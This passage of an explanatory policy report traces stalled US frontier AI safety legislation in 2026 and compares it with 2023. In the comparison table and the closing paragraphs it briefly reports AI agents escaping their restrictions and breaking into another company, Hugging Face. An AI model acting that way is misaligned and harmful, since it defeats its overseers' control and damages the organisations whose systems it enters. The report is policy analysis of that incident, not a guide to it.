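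Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and would not accept preemption in return for a weak federal standard. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, took her public criticism as a sign that the bill would face difficulty. Thune could in theory have advanced the bill without her support, but it needed 60 votes and could not pass if it lost many Democrats.

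Cruz had already canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on children's safety. Duball wrote in July that Cruz would probably want the administration's approval before taking a package of technology bills to his committee. After Trump called the danger a hoax, the administration looked unlikely to approve a bill that could block an American company's model.

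*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. He called this frustrating. The senators had still not published a text.

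### Warner's bill and its rivals

Warner tried a faster route that same day by asking the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would have required developers to give the government access to their models 45 days before release. Cruz objected, which was enough to stop it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate did pass two of Warner's less contentious bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

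Warner probably didn't expect to succeed, because unanimous consent works only for bills that no senator opposes. His failed request is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Even if Cruz had not objected, the House had already gone home and Trump could have vetoed the bill.

An earlier Warner bill from July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), shows how this kind of access rule could work. It would have required a developer to give a frontier model, including its weights, to a center at the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release. The developer would also have had to enter the model in a public registry. A board of government and outside experts would have determined which abilities made a model dangerous. A developer that broke the access rule would have had a week to withdraw the model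 and provide access before facing penalties of at least $100,000 a day.

That minimum fine comes to $36.5 million a year, which a leading AI company could easily pay. The July bill also gave the agency no power to block a model that did badly. The government would have learned about the danger three weeks early and could have warned power grid operators, for example. The 45 days in the September bill would have given them more time to prepare.

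Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, went to the other extreme on September 3, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for outlawing it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

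The ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be changed to do so. It also covers AI that can plan and carry out the overthrow of the government. The first part is so wide that a court might decide some products on sale are illegal, since models in 2026 already match skilled people at many kinds of work. Altman's 2023 proposal left the threshold for a license undefined, but a mistake about the threshold matters much more when the penalty is prison.

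Others took positions in between. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed certifying new models, making companies liable and creating a federal agency, which was close to what Altman and several senators had discussed in 2023. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted people to be able to shut down powerful models with a "kill switch". Lieu's office noted that the Commerce Department had already used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials could therefore limit some models under existing law, though export controls are an awkward substitute for a safety rule.

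Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their testing bill. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The FRONTIER Act, which would provide for audits and emergency orders, was also pending in the House. Congress had gone from a one-page licensing plan with no bill in 2023 to many bills three years later, but their supporters had not agreed on one.

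### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. In Kingdon's terms, the politics will have changed in Congress but not in the White House. Democratic leaders will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep a bill from a vote. Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, where she would have much more power to push for the independent testing she has demanded.

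The Democrats' victory makes a hearing, a markup and perhaps a House vote much easier to get, but Cruz will still be able to object to unanimous consent and join a filibuster. A statute will also still need either Trump's signature or a veto override. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, many of them Republicans.

Lieu had privately suggested before the election that Democrats create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, according to Solender. A single committee could reduce the problem of several committees each handling part of a bill. But the House often gives select committees the power to investigate without the power to send bills to the floor. Unless Lieu's committee had both powers, it could spend a year producing another report like the one he and Jay Obernolte published in 2024.

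Some Democrats will want to go further. According to Reason magazine, Casar said in November that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be narrower than his September bill and closer to a statement by OpenAI's Lehane, who wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. The law would still have to define recursive self-improvement when AI already does part of the research at the leading companies.

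The annual defense bill was the outgoing Congress's last good chance. As of early December, neither it nor any other bill had put a duty on frontier developers into law. After Cruz's lame-duck markup, both chambers would have had to vote within a few weeks, and Trump had given no indication that he wanted to sign the result.

### Comparing 2023 with 2026

| Factor | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Mainly predictions about future models | AI agents had escaped restrictions and broken into another company |
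| Companies' requests | Licenses from some, tests or existing agencies from others | Mandatory testing and reporting from OpenAI; disagreement over the Senate draft |
| Proposals in Congress | A one-page licensing plan and weaker bills | Several detailed bills, but no published text from the main Senate talks |
| Public opinion | Most agreed extinction was worth preventing; 68% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |
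| President | Biden, who asked Congress to act | Trump, who called the danger a hoax |
| Senate leader | Schumer, who wanted legislation | Thune, who was negotiating a bill |
| House majority | Republican, wary of new rules | Republican, wary of new rules |
| Time left in that Congress | About 19 months | Less than four months |
| State frontier safety laws | None | California, New York and Illinois |

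In 2023, the president and a Senate leader wanted to act and had enough time, but there was little evidence of harm and no finished licensing bill. In 2026, the evidence was better and the proposals were more complete, but the president opposed them, Congress was about to leave Washington, and the states had laws important enough to fight over. Kingdon's theory describes this well, because each year lacked something that the other had.

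The theory that a law passes only when the problem, the solution and the politics are all ready fits this case a little too easily. After any failure, one can look back and find that one of the three was not quite ready, so the theory is hard to prove wrong. It is more useful for predicting what comes next. If the theory is right, a serious incident in 2027 should have a better chance of leading to a law if supporters have already agreed on a text, and a poor chance if they are still arguing about whether to preempt state laws.

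Too much changed between the two cases to isolate a cause. The Republican majority in the House could explain both failures, but so could the filibuster or the absence of mass casualties. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in May 2023. Biden would probably have signed a modest testing law, and Schumer would have had over a year to find the votes, but the House might still have rejected it.

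The comparison rules out the simplest version of the explanation, because a more urgent and specific warning, with a real incident behind it and most of the public in favor, did not produce a law within three months. The warning had some effect on Trump, who went from calling the danger a hoax to signing a voluntary accord on AI safety in 15 days. But three months is a short time to judge by. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months, and the 1938 drug law took most of a year after the Massengill poisonings.
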